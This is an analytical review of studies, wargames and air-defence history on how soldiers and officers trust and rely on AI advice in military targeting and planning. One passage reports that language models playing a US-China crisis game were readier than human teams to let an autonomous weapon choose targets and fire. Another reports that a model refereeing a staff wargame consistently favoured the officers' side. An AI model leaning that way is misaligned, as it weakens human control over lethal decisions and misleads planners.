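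The trainees seem to have been too quick to fire, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees tended to hesitate before shooting. They report that in clear footage trainees were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, and 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. This can't be correct if armed and unarmed people were about equally common, because overall accuracy would then have been above 82% instead of 77.6%. The figures make sense if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were right. Nearly a third of the shots would then have hit someone unarmed. On this reading, trainees shot roughly 95% of the armed people and 40% of the unarmed people in clear footage, and about 90% and 50% in blurred footage.

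The trainees were also very confident, even when they were wrong, and those who watched the blurred footage were more confident than those who watched the clear footage. The two groups differed in other ways (a third of the second group had experience with similar scenarios, against 11% of the first), so the blur may not have caused the difference in confidence. But the finding complicates the idea that soldiers will turn to AI when they can't see well, because they may first have to notice that they can't.

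The trainees' accounts of how the labels affected them differ from their results. In clear footage, 52% said that a correct label had not affected their decision, compared with about 38% in blurred footage. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues infer that trainees relied more on labels when they saw less. That reliance should have made decisions better when labels were correct and worse when they were incorrect, but neither happened. The labels may have changed how sure the trainees felt without changing what they did.

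### Advice about what the soldier can and cannot see

The Israeli participants had to judge a target from what a source told them, whereas the Australians had a video. This difference affects how much attention the advice deserved.

Suppose a gunner is 95% sure, from the video, that someone is holding a rifle. Those are odds of 19 to 1. A label that is right 80% of the time then identifies the object as a camera. The label is four times as likely to read "camera" when the object is a camera as when it is a rifle, so the odds fall to

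19 × (1/4) = 4.75 to 1

After this advice, the gunner should still be about 83% sure that it is a rifle, while an officer who has no video and started with even odds should be 80% sure that it is a camera. If the AI's label is right only half the time, as in the Australian experiment, neither should change their estimate.

The gunner may still have reason to heed the label, because the rule was to fire only after positive identification. A gunner who would fire when 95% sure might reasonably hold fire at 83%. Good advice can prevent a shot without changing the gunner's best guess about what the person is holding. Researchers who ask soldiers only what they think they see would miss this effect.

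This comparison could also explain why source data mattered in Israel. When participants had little other evidence, the source's identity was one of the few signs of whether the report was true. Three pieces of source data gave them something else to judge, much as the video did for the Australians. In both studies, people seem to have given less weight to the AI's standing as a source when they had their own evidence.

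*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments that lie between these cases. Participants decided whether images showed enemies or civilians, and could reverse that decision after hearing from an AI agent. They then chose whether to launch a missile. They didn't know that the agent's advice was random. The researchers found too much trust, where the Australians had found none. The images were deliberately ambiguous, though, so participants had good reason to doubt their first impressions. The task also did not imitate military procedures for identifying targets, and it cannot show how trained officers would behave.

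These studies differ in too many other ways to prove that access to evidence explains the results. An experiment could test this directly by showing soldiers the same recommended strike with and without a video of the target, and varying how often the recommendation was right. If access to evidence is the explanation, soldiers with a clear video should care much less whether the recommendation came from a person or a machine.

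### Advice about whose lives to put first

An adviser can also make a moral recommendation when all the facts are already known. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of advice with 62 American cadets who had worked with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant for three months in a simulated command centre. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in a war. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would result in about six million deaths, while sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers would result in about four million.

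Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets advised by a robot, 20 changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. Next, the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. In the end, 19 cadets protected civilians more than they had at the start, and one protected them less.

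The robot and the human seem to have been about equally persuasive, but with such small groups a difference of up to about 26 percentage points could be due to chance. Some cadets may also have changed their answer because being asked again implied that the first one was unsatisfactory, and there was no comparison group that answered three times without advice. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether the second was more persuasive because it protected civilians or because it came last.

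Cadets' written explanations again show that trust and reliance can differ. One cadet wrote of the robot, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others made similar comments. Nobody raised that objection to the human adviser. Yet cadets advised by the robot changed their answers about as much as those advised by the human. A robot's advice can still remind a cadet who distrusts its morals that one option would kill fewer people.

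The cadets' willingness to take a robot's advice here does not contradict the Israeli findings. The cadets knew how many people would die under each option, so they did not need to trust the robot's information, whereas the Israeli participants had to consider whether the information was true.

### Felt responsibility

AI advice may change how responsible soldiers feel even if it doesn't change what they do. Dobos and colleagues describe a worry that soldiers will use AI as a moral buffer, taking less care because they can share the blame with the machine. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) examined part of this process with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels.

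Participants played drone pilots who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some trials, with no risk to civilians or infrastructure, and clearly wrong in others. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and in some trials an AI system made a recommendation after they had read the details. They then saw the outcome and rated their responsibility for the decision from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

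Participants rated their feeling of responsibility at 75.2 on average without AI and 69.1 with it. The difference was statistically significant (p = .002), but it amounts to only 3% of the scale, and participants still felt largely responsible. Ratings also fell slightly under time pressure, from 73.3 to 70.8, and Salatino and colleagues take this as support for the idea that hurried people rely too much on machines. But that comparison combines trials with and without AI, so people may just feel less responsible for a decision they had only four seconds to make.

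Salatino and colleagues expected participants in a hurry to rely more on the AI, but the decisions provide no evidence that they did. Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the dilemmas. The type of case was the only factor the researchers reported as affecting the attack rate. But the attack rate is a poor measure of reliance. If the AI recommended attacking in some dilemmas and holding back in others, participants could have followed it every time without changing the average. To measure reliance, the researchers would need to compare decisions after each kind of recommendation.

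The Belgian study supports the moral-buffer theory's claim that people feel somewhat less responsible when a machine advises them, but not its claim that they then decide with less care. The study also compared AI advice only with no advice. A human adviser might reduce a pilot's sense of responsibility just as much, or more, since a person, unlike a machine, can share the blame. That could be one reason the Israeli participants were more willing to approve a strike when a human intelligence officer supported it.

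## What happens when officers use AI in wargames and planning exercises?

In recent planning exercises, officers with AI worked much faster than officers without it. In one exercise, the best software also produced workable plans about twice as often as people did. The tools can be useful, but the exercises are weak evidence about trust because the organisers have published almost nothing on how often officers followed the AI's advice or whether they could tell good advice from bad. The best-designed game, about a crisis between the United States and China, randomly varied the accuracy of an AI weapon, but that AI did not advise the players.

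### What a wargame can show that a survey cannot

In a typical game at the US Naval War College, two opposing teams write orders, a panel of experts decides what happens, and the teams plan their next move. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes such games as a way to study how people decide under stress, in competition and with incomplete information. The experiments on cadets and soldiers left out most of these conditions. In a wargame, officers can raise or settle a colleague's doubts about the software, and the enemy can use the time they spend checking a recommendation. A team that accepts bad advice in one move also has to deal with the result in the next, so a researcher can see whether it becomes more careful.

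Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think games are arguably more realistic than surveys because players' decisions have consequences. They add that when organisers run a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players made their decisions, which the players explain in a debrief. A debrief could reveal why a team ignored an AI's warning, but it is weaker evidence of how much the AI influenced the team, since people often misjudge that influence, as the Australian trainees did.

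Researchers cannot tell from one game what effect the AI had, because a team that plans well with a new tool may just be a good team. They need a control group of similar teams that play the same scenario without the tool. They also need many teams, because people who plan together influence each other, so a plan agreed on by six officers counts as one observation.

Few wargame organisers study how AI affects officers' decisions, partly because it is expensive and partly because they have other aims, such as teaching students or improving software. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), for example, describes a game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI opponent. The organisers were testing how well the AI imitated a state, not evaluating the attachés' decisions. Even Scale AI, an AI vendor, complains about the shortage of evidence in *Agentic Warfare*, which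 describes the American military's experiments with AI in wargames as "weakly instrumented" and lacking comparisons.

### The US Army staff college

A staff at the US Army Command and General Staff College used a language model as a referee while testing two draft courses of action. Thad Weist, an instructor there, and the student majors Skyler Kepley and Braxton Musgrove describe the trial in *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal). The staff worked through each friendly action, the enemy's reaction and the friendly response, and the model estimated the result of each turn. The organisers gave it Army doctrine, the operation order and data on both sides' forces.

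For the first course of action, the officers described every friendly action to the model in detail. The model consistently favoured their side, so they often had to intervene. For the second course of action, they ran two copies of the model. One received a similarly detailed description, and the other received only the main effort and key tasks. The officers judged the results from the copy with less detail far more realistic.

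The most revealing episode came in the third turn, when three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the friendly force would keep 75% of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40%. The staff thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's explanation was that aircraft and artillery were fully available to support the attack, whereas the staff had assumed without noticing that this support would have little effect. They then reran the turn with weaker support:

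| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and colleagues conclude that the test proved the model's logic sound. The staff did well to doubt a result, look for the reason and change their minds only after a test. But the test shows only that the model's estimates fell when support got worse, as anyone would expect, and not that 75% was the right starting figure. The staff would have learned more by working out the losses by hand from the doctrinal tables, or by asking officers who had not seen the model's answer. They could also have rerun the turn without changing anything, because language models can give different answers to the same question, and a five-point gap might reflect only that variation.

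It is also a little worrying that the result they accepted favoured their own side, because the model was known to have made that error in the first course of action. A good explanation may have persuaded them to accept the same error. Other evidence suggests that a convincing account from a language model is a poor guide to its accuracy. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a trial wargame in which models playing by themselves produced coherent stories but made serious procedural errors. When people joined in, the models were better at teaching the rules than at carrying them out.

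Compton and colleagues, who run wargames for the Navy, warn that people often accept a computer model's ruling without question, though they would argue with a human referee. The Army staff did question the model's results, so the warning didn't hold in that case. But Weist and colleagues picked this episode to illustrate their findings, and they don't count how many of the model's results the staff accepted, changed or rejected.

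Another article in Small Wars Journal comes closer to a controlled comparison. Two staff groups of 16 officer-students each, including four from allied and partner countries, planned for three days and then wargamed their plans with AI. Together, the two groups completed nine full turns and part of another in under three hours, or about four or five turns per group. Teams working without AI completed one or two in the same period, so the groups using AI worked at least twice as fast.

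The number of turns measures how fast a staff works, and a staff could go faster by questioning less. The two groups also had the software run hundreds of random variations within each turn, which the article equates to 900 turns of ordinary wargaming. That comparison is too generous because the variations all share the software's assumptions. They show how much the results depend on luck, but if the software overestimates the effect of artillery, it will do so in every variation.

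### Baltic and British courses

The Baltic Defence College's best-documented AI event was a workshop, not a wargame. In February 2025, the college brought together 13 organisations from the Baltic and Nordic countries, including military schools, defence ministries and parts of NATO headquarters (Combes, 2025, *Educating Tomorrow's Leaders*). In three AI-assisted sessions, participants identified threats from AI, discussed how people and AI should share decisions, and listed what their institutions would need.

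Combes draws from the discussions three ways to divide work between people and AI: AI finds patterns in data and people judge what they mean; AI generates options and people weigh the ethics; people set objectives and AI watches for changes. The participants also wanted command, meaning leadership, authority and responsibility, to stay with people. Like the Finnish staff officers' views, these are views about how officers ought to use AI. They don't show whether an officer who is supposed to weigh the ethics of ten AI-generated options would do so.

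Combes also cites a Swedish-led study of the Comprehensive Shield 2025 exercises, in which AI generated courses of action three times faster than traditional planning while commanders kept the authority to choose. This doesn't show how often commanders rejected the AI's first choice.

British staff courses have published even less about officers' use of AI advice. The Defence Academy's main course for mid-career officers had 260 students in 2025, from Britain and 50 partner countries. According to the Defence Academy's *Advanced Command and Staff Course symposium explores key defence concepts* (2025), the course encouraged them to use language models in three-week research projects. These projects involved research rather than operational planning, and the Academy did not report which of the models' suggestions the students kept.

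A second British example involved no AI advice but illustrates a good objection to it. On the Higher Command and Staff Course, 40 colonels and one-star officers planned a humanitarian intervention in Somalia. Professional Wargaming's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Risks for Defence & Wargaming* reports that their solutions varied widely and that this variety made them much better. The presentation contrasts this variety with computer optimisation, which can make plans predictable and fragile. If every staff takes the top recommendation from the same software, an enemy with similar software could guess the plan. An officer might therefore have a sound reason to reject a high-scoring recommendation, and a study that counted every such rejection as algorithm aversion would misclassify some of them.

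### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has run the largest published series of tests. In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software companies and a military team spend about two weeks building AI tools for one part of an air battle manager's job. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, test the tools in simulated battles in Las Vegas. In May 2026, a larger event called MASH linked three kinds of tool, and another DASH followed in July.

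| Experiment | Task | People without AI | AI tools | Quality of the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and desirable against something detected | Not published | About 7 times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Error rate similar to people's |
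| DASH 3, autumn 2025 | Draft courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tools |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and draft in sequence | One task in 50–60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | Not published |
| DASH, July 2026 | Joint air and space battle management | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The reported gain in speed depends on what is counted. In DASH 2, the machines took eight seconds and the humans took 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times because it counts options, and the machines also produced more of them. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, put the gain in speed at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force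 DASH wargame* (2025).

The quality figures for DASH 3 should be read with more caution. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the tool that scored 97% had reworked all of it into a format its software could process. Battle managers doing familiar work would probably score above 48%. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

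### Whether anyone measured reliance

The official releases give no figure for reliance in any of these experiments. Air Force Research Laboratory researchers collected data on operators' performance, workload and "teaming dynamics" in DASH 2, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes specialists analysing workload again in July 2026. The researchers may therefore have records of which recommendations crews accepted, but the Air Force has not published any.

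The evidence on trust consists mostly of remarks by participants. After DASH 1, a release reposted by MilitarySpot cited "anecdotal evidence" that the tools made operators more confident in their decisions. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that she had begun as a sceptic. She said some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust because they gave her a good starting point. Her comment fits conditional trust, since she revised her opinion after seeing what the tool could do but still expected to finish the plan herself. However, a public affairs officer chose the quotation, and participants who disliked the tools may have been left out of the article.

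The published numbers also measure the software more than the crews. The 97% figure covers the machine's recommendations but not the plans that officers adopted after seeing them. The crews might have improved the recommendations, made them worse, or picked the wrong ones.

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem but had only about three minutes, so battle managers have to rely in practice on the software's ranking. Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop that the tools often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. That confidence is helpful only if the reasons are better when the ranking is right than when it is wrong. A general told Breaking Defense that the errors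 in DASH 2 were subtle, such as failing to consider which sensor suits the weather.

Linking several tools makes checking harder still. In the May 2026 experiment, one tool identified an object, a second matched forces to it and a third drafted courses of action. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of cases. An officer who looks only at the final plan might trust it as a 90% tool, when more than a quarter of the plans contain an error from somewhere in the chain.

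Time savings can't settle the matter, because a crew saves the most time by not checking the AI's output. Captain Adam Sochia said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes a task, far longer than software needs to generate options, so the crew was evidently doing more than accepting them. How much of the gain came from the AI is unclear, because he was comparing the team's speed with its speed a week earlier, and it had practiced since then.

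The usual DASH design has the same problem. In DASH 1, crews worked through a scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment*. In July 2026 the organisers again compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that operators and companies could see measurements from each run straight away. Operators also sat beside the developers and suggested improvements. This is a sensible way to build software, but people who helped build a tool and watched its scores rise may trust it more than the crews who receive it later.

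Ohlund said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that the experiments are helping to distinguish a human in the loop, who helps construct the decision, from a human on the loop, who makes only the final choice after the computer has sorted the recommendations. The Air Force has good reason to start measuring reliance, because an officer on the loop has fewer chances to notice a mistake.

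### The US–China crisis game

Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran an experiment within a wargame. The 214 players were national security experts with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence and academia, so only some were officers. They formed 48 teams and played senior officials advising the president on a crisis near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats were manoeuvring dangerously close to an American aircraft carrier group, and its commander had asked to switch on a new AI defence system.

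The system could tell friend from foe and choose targets, and it was 25–30% more effective when it fired without human approval. It had passed its tests, but nobody had used it in a crisis. The researchers randomly assigned each team to hear that it assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and that its crew had either basic or extensive training. Each team then recommended rules for using it. Teams could let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while people decided whether to fire, or leave both decisions to people. They could also order the ships to hold fire.

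Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams chose. This is surprising because officers in the war college experiment put more trust in precise systems. The teams may have seen the choice as a matter of principle or of escalation, and would have kept the same rules for any machine. The president had instructed them to protect American lives first but also to avoid escalating the crisis, which even an accurate weapon could turn into a war.

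The game was probably too small to tell. If half of the 48 teams received each description and about half of them chose a given option, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be

1.96 × √(0.25/24 + 0.25/24) ≈ 0.28

so accuracy could have changed the decisions of a quarter of the teams without the researchers detecting it. An earlier analysis of 107 players in 21 teams did show a tendency for accuracy to matter, but it was too weak to count as a finding. Language models that played the same game were readier than the human teams to hand decisions to the weapon, with GPT-3.5 favouring automatic fire and GPT-4 automated targeting.

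In the second move, every team learned that the AI system had opened fire and killed Chinese fishermen. The researchers then randomly described China as either seeking to escalate or content with the status quo, which changed the teams' responses. Teams also tended to be consistent between moves. Those that had made aggressive choices in the first move had a 94% chance of doing so in the second, compared with 65% for those that had made de-escalatory ones. "Aggressive" was a broad category that included gathering intelligence and letting people decide when to fire.

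By the second move, the AI had just failed badly, yet none of the response options on the players' form concerned whether to keep using it. A question about that would have shown whether teams who had heard that the system was 95–99% accurate forgave the mistake more readily than the others. The players' choices are better evidence of trust than a rating, because the players had to recommend how much to delegate. But they were setting rules for a weapon, and never had to decide whether to take an AI's advice about the crisis itself.

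### What a controlled game would need

No one appears to have published a game in which a random selection of officer teams received AI advice and the rest did not. *Snow Globe* (2025), on the CIA's website, describes a step in that direction, a game that paired six people with AI agents of different temperaments, but six players are too few for more than preliminary findings.

A controlled version could follow the design of the West Point experiment. Each team would write a plan, see a recommendation from either an AI or a human staff officer, and then keep its plan, adopt the recommendation or combine them. A third group would get no advice, to show whether the advice was useful. The software would have to stay the same throughout the trial, and the judges scoring the plans should not know which ones were written with AI help.

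The researchers would also have to plant mistakes. A tool as good as the best one in DASH 3 gives bad advice 3% of the time, so a team with 20 problems would see an average of 0.6 bad recommendations, too few to show whether the team would catch them. The planted mistakes should be ones a competent staff could find, such as recommending a sensor that can't see through cloud.

The number of teams depends on how many mistakes each one sees. Suppose teams follow wrong advice about half the time, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points between AI and human advice. With one planted mistake per team, they need about 98 teams in each group. With *k* mistakes per team, they need

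98 × (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*) / *k*

where *ρ* is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between teams, such as some being more sceptical than others. If *ρ* is 0.2, the requirements for the two advice groups are:

| Planted mistakes per team | Teams in each group | Players in both groups, in teams of six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 1,176 |
| 5 | 36 | 432 |
| 10 | 28 | 336 |
| 20 | 24 | 288 |

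Five mistakes among 20 problems seems a reasonable compromise, because a tool that erred much more often would make any team suspicious. The group without advice would add 36 teams, for a total of 108. A course the size of the British one could provide 43 teams of six a year, so three years of students would be enough. Colleges already run planning exercises for these officers, and most of the extra work would be writing the flawed recommendations and recording how each team responded to them.

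## Does trust depend on rank, service branch or task?

Officers' trust depends on the task, but the evidence that it depends on rank or service branch is much weaker. Lushenko presented the same war college officers with AI systems for different tasks, and they trusted intelligence systems somewhat more than strike systems. Claims about rank are based mainly on comparing studies of cadets with studies of colonels, but those studies used different questions. The main evidence for an effect of branch is a contrast between two air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which the services' training and procedures explain at least as well as their cultures do.

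### Cadets and colonels

Researchers often assume that junior personnel will trust AI more than their seniors do. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) examined this assumption in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, a survey experiment on cadets.

The results don't show a simple gap between generations. In the Army War College podcast with colleagues, Lushenko said that cadets could be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare, in which machines direct people, about as much as they already trust AI used for strategic decisions. Lushenko added that cadets might be "digital immigrants" as much as digital natives, who may have to learn to trust the technology just as older officers do. Lushenko gave no figures for this comparison. A survey experiment is better at showing which descriptions of a system raise a cadet's rating than at showing what a year of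 training would do.

Lushenko's remark implies that cadets currently trust AI more to help with strategy than to command soldiers. Senior officers seem to lean the other way, since their trust fell furthest when AI made strategy. Perhaps each group is most wary of AI in the job it expects to do. A new lieutenant might have to take orders from AI in minotaur warfare, while a colonel might see AI take over the planning that colonels do. If so, a survey that asked both groups about "AI" in general could miss this difference. This is only a hypothesis, because no single study put the same scenarios to both groups.

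The war college conjoint experiment compares ranks within one study, but over a narrow range. Most of the sample ranked between major and colonel, or the naval equivalents. A major is two promotions below colonel, while a cadet is six steps below. Lushenko reports that trust varied with rank only "to a limited degree", and suggests that a shared professional culture makes senior officers think alike. The article's text does not give the size of the difference. The only background characteristic Lushenko singles out in the results is whether officers endorsed congressional approval of military AI.

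The sample could have revealed a large split between the more junior and more senior officers, but not a small one. Suppose that officers' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, and that the roughly 100 officers divided evenly into two groups by rank. The margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × 0.15 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.06

or about a quarter of a step on the five-point scale. An uneven division would make it larger.

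The trust ratings from the war college officers and the West Point cadets are not directly comparable. The senior officers' ratings averaged around 0.65 and the cadets' averaged 0.61, but the officers rated particular weapons and sensors in 2023, while the cadets responded to seven general statements about AI in 2025. The officers' ratings also depended on the profiles they were shown, and a few more civilian deaths in those profiles would have lowered their average below the cadets'.

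### Rank, age and familiarity with AI

Even a well-measured gap between cadets and colonels would be hard to interpret, because age and generation are tied together in any single survey:

year of survey = year of birth + age

An officer who was 45 when surveyed in 2023 was born in about 1978. If that officer distrusts AI, the reason might be the caution of middle age or a childhood without the internet, and the survey can't show which. Researchers could try to separate the two by asking majors the same questions now and in fifteen years, but the later majors would be judging a different technology.

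Rank is easier to separate from age. Some lieutenants served for years as enlisted soldiers before becoming officers, and are as old as many majors. If they answered like other lieutenants, the job would seem to matter more than age, while answers closer to those of majors would point to age or length of service.

Surveys need to measure familiarity with AI separately from age, because people of the same age can differ widely in it, as the West Point cadets and young civilians did. Young people are not necessarily enthusiastic about AI either. Lushenko cites research suggesting that those born between 1997 and 2007 are sceptical of it.

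An effect of education could also be mistaken for an effect of rank. In the war college experiment that varied the level of command, Lushenko (2023) found that officers with more education trusted military AI less. Officers tend to earn more degrees as they are promoted, so colonels might be warier than lieutenants because they have studied more. But education was not randomly assigned, and officers who pursue further degrees may have been more sceptical to begin with.

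Sparrow's more basic objection in the podcast was that it is a mistake to defer to digital natives merely because they are used to digital tools. People who grow up with a technology may understand it better than their elders, but they may also stop noticing faults that alarmed an earlier generation. Senior officers also shouldn't assume that juniors share their attitudes, because if a commander introduces a tool without knowing how its users feel about it, they may not use it as planned.

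### Comparisons between the services

No published study appears to directly compare how much army, navy, air force and marine officers trust the same decision-support system. Lushenko's conjoint sample came from an Army college and a Navy college, but both also admit students from other services, so an officer's college does not reliably indicate his or her branch. With about 50 officers at each college, the margin of error would again be about 0.06.

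An academy that teaches all the service branches is a better place to compare them. Galliott and Wyatt surveyed trainees at one, the Australian Defence Force Academy, for *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Trainees there are close in age and rank and share many of the same teachers, so a difference between the services would be easier to interpret than one between two war colleges. But trainees have had little time to absorb the habits of their service, so finding no difference among them would not rule out one developing later.

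### Air-strike controllers and drones

The largest American study to cover all four services, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, is about drones. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed and interviewed about 450 people who direct or observe air strikes from the ground. The study was published in full in 2019. Many people in these jobs are enlisted, so the study isn't limited to officers.

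In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018), respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the danger to the aircrew, to troops on the ground, to the mission and to civilians. They preferred crewed aircraft when troops were under fire. The paper describes the preferences as strong and common to many demographic groups. This suggests that branch was not the main influence, but it is weaker evidence than separate figures for each service would be, especially because respondents recruited one another.

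Schneider and Macdonald (2016) give some of the reasons in *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*. Although the survey did not ask about particular aircraft, respondents wrote in more than 100 preferences, and 48% of these were for the A-10, a slow, heavily armed aircraft built to support ground troops. The AC-130 gunship came next with 13%. Some controllers admired the A-10's gun and its ability to stay overhead. But most of the conversations were about the pilot, and one controller said that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform". Controllers wanted someone who trained mainly to protect ground troops and flew low enough to share the danger.

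The write-in answers probably make this enthusiasm look more widespread than it was. The A-10 was mentioned about 50 times in some 500 surveys and interviews, at most one mention for every ten, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to add an unprompted comment.

Critics thought that the respondents knew too little about drones. Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in War on the Rocks, a national security website, that Macdonald and Schneider had not said how many respondents had ever called in a strike from one. Macdonald and Schneider replied that, on average, 20% of the strikes that respondents had controlled involved uncrewed aircraft. Neither combat service nor experience of controlling an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference. Respondents who had controlled a larger than average share of drone strikes liked drones slightly more, but this could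 easily be chance (p = .308). Among those who had more contact with drone crews, the share who preferred drones doubled, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = .115), which in a sample this large suggests that the share was small to begin with.

Another article in War on the Rocks argued that the survey was out of date. During the battle for Raqqa in Syria, a commander described endless demand for drone support, even though other aircraft were available. The commander's account is evidence of what units asked for, which a survey can't provide. It doesn't quite contradict the controllers, because a unit may want a drone overhead all day and still prefer a crewed aircraft when the enemy is about to overrun it. The account also reached the public through an Air Force news release.

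The study's main limitation for research on AI is that people flew the drones by remote control. The controllers were choosing between a pilot overhead and a pilot far away, so their preference can't be an aversion to algorithms. The preference may still be relevant to AI, because Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence that an aircraft can do the job from willingness to use it, which they call trust. Some controllers may have doubted the drone's abilities, but others wanted an adviser or protector with something to lose, which software wouldn't have even if it became more accurate.

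### Patriot and Aegis

Two air-defence systems provide the best-known contrast between the services. Patriot is the Army's ground-based missile system, and Aegis protects Navy ships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire without human input. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for CSET, match their modes as follows:

| Who does what | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
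|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each radar contact | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies contacts | Automatic identification mode | Three settings, which crews can use separately or together |
| Software picks out threats and a person fires | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special |

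The Army and Navy used these similar machines differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Critics said crews' training consisted of rote drills and neglected judgment. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each contact, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for distinguishing friend from foe might be faulty.

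In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some cases the system was in semiautomatic mode, and a person approved the attack on a misidentified aircraft. This looks like automation bias, since the crew could have refused and didn't. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, wrote that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". According to Breaking Defense, crews made only 11 launches, and they hit the F-18 after the Army had introduced new safety measures to put people firmly in control.

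The Navy's disaster, the USS *Vincennes*' shootdown of an airliner in 1988, came from the opposite error. The ship's Aegis system showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, and nearly 300 people died. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels when the airliner took off. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

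Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. The difference in doctrine is well documented, but it is hard to attribute to the culture of each branch. Patriot's default mode was partly a response to ballistic missiles, and any service defending against them might have chosen it. A ship can also put more trained people around a display than a missile battery can. The accidents happened in different wars, 15 years apart, and the *Vincennes* crew was under attack. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so the Navy's scepticism about its equipment may be partly a result of that accident rather than a cause of it.

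The manual also gives reason to doubt that a bias towards human judgment makes a crew more cautious. It instructed sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and had received no correct friendly signal. A crew that followed this rule would distrust the equipment and still fire.

Accidents can't show how often either service's crews relied on their systems correctly, because nobody investigates when a crew accepts a correct identification or overrules a wrong one. Patriot crews might have overruled many wrong identifications before the two they accepted, and Aegis crews might have accepted thousands of correct ones before the *Vincennes* crew made its mistake. To compare the services, researchers would also need records of the uneventful cases.

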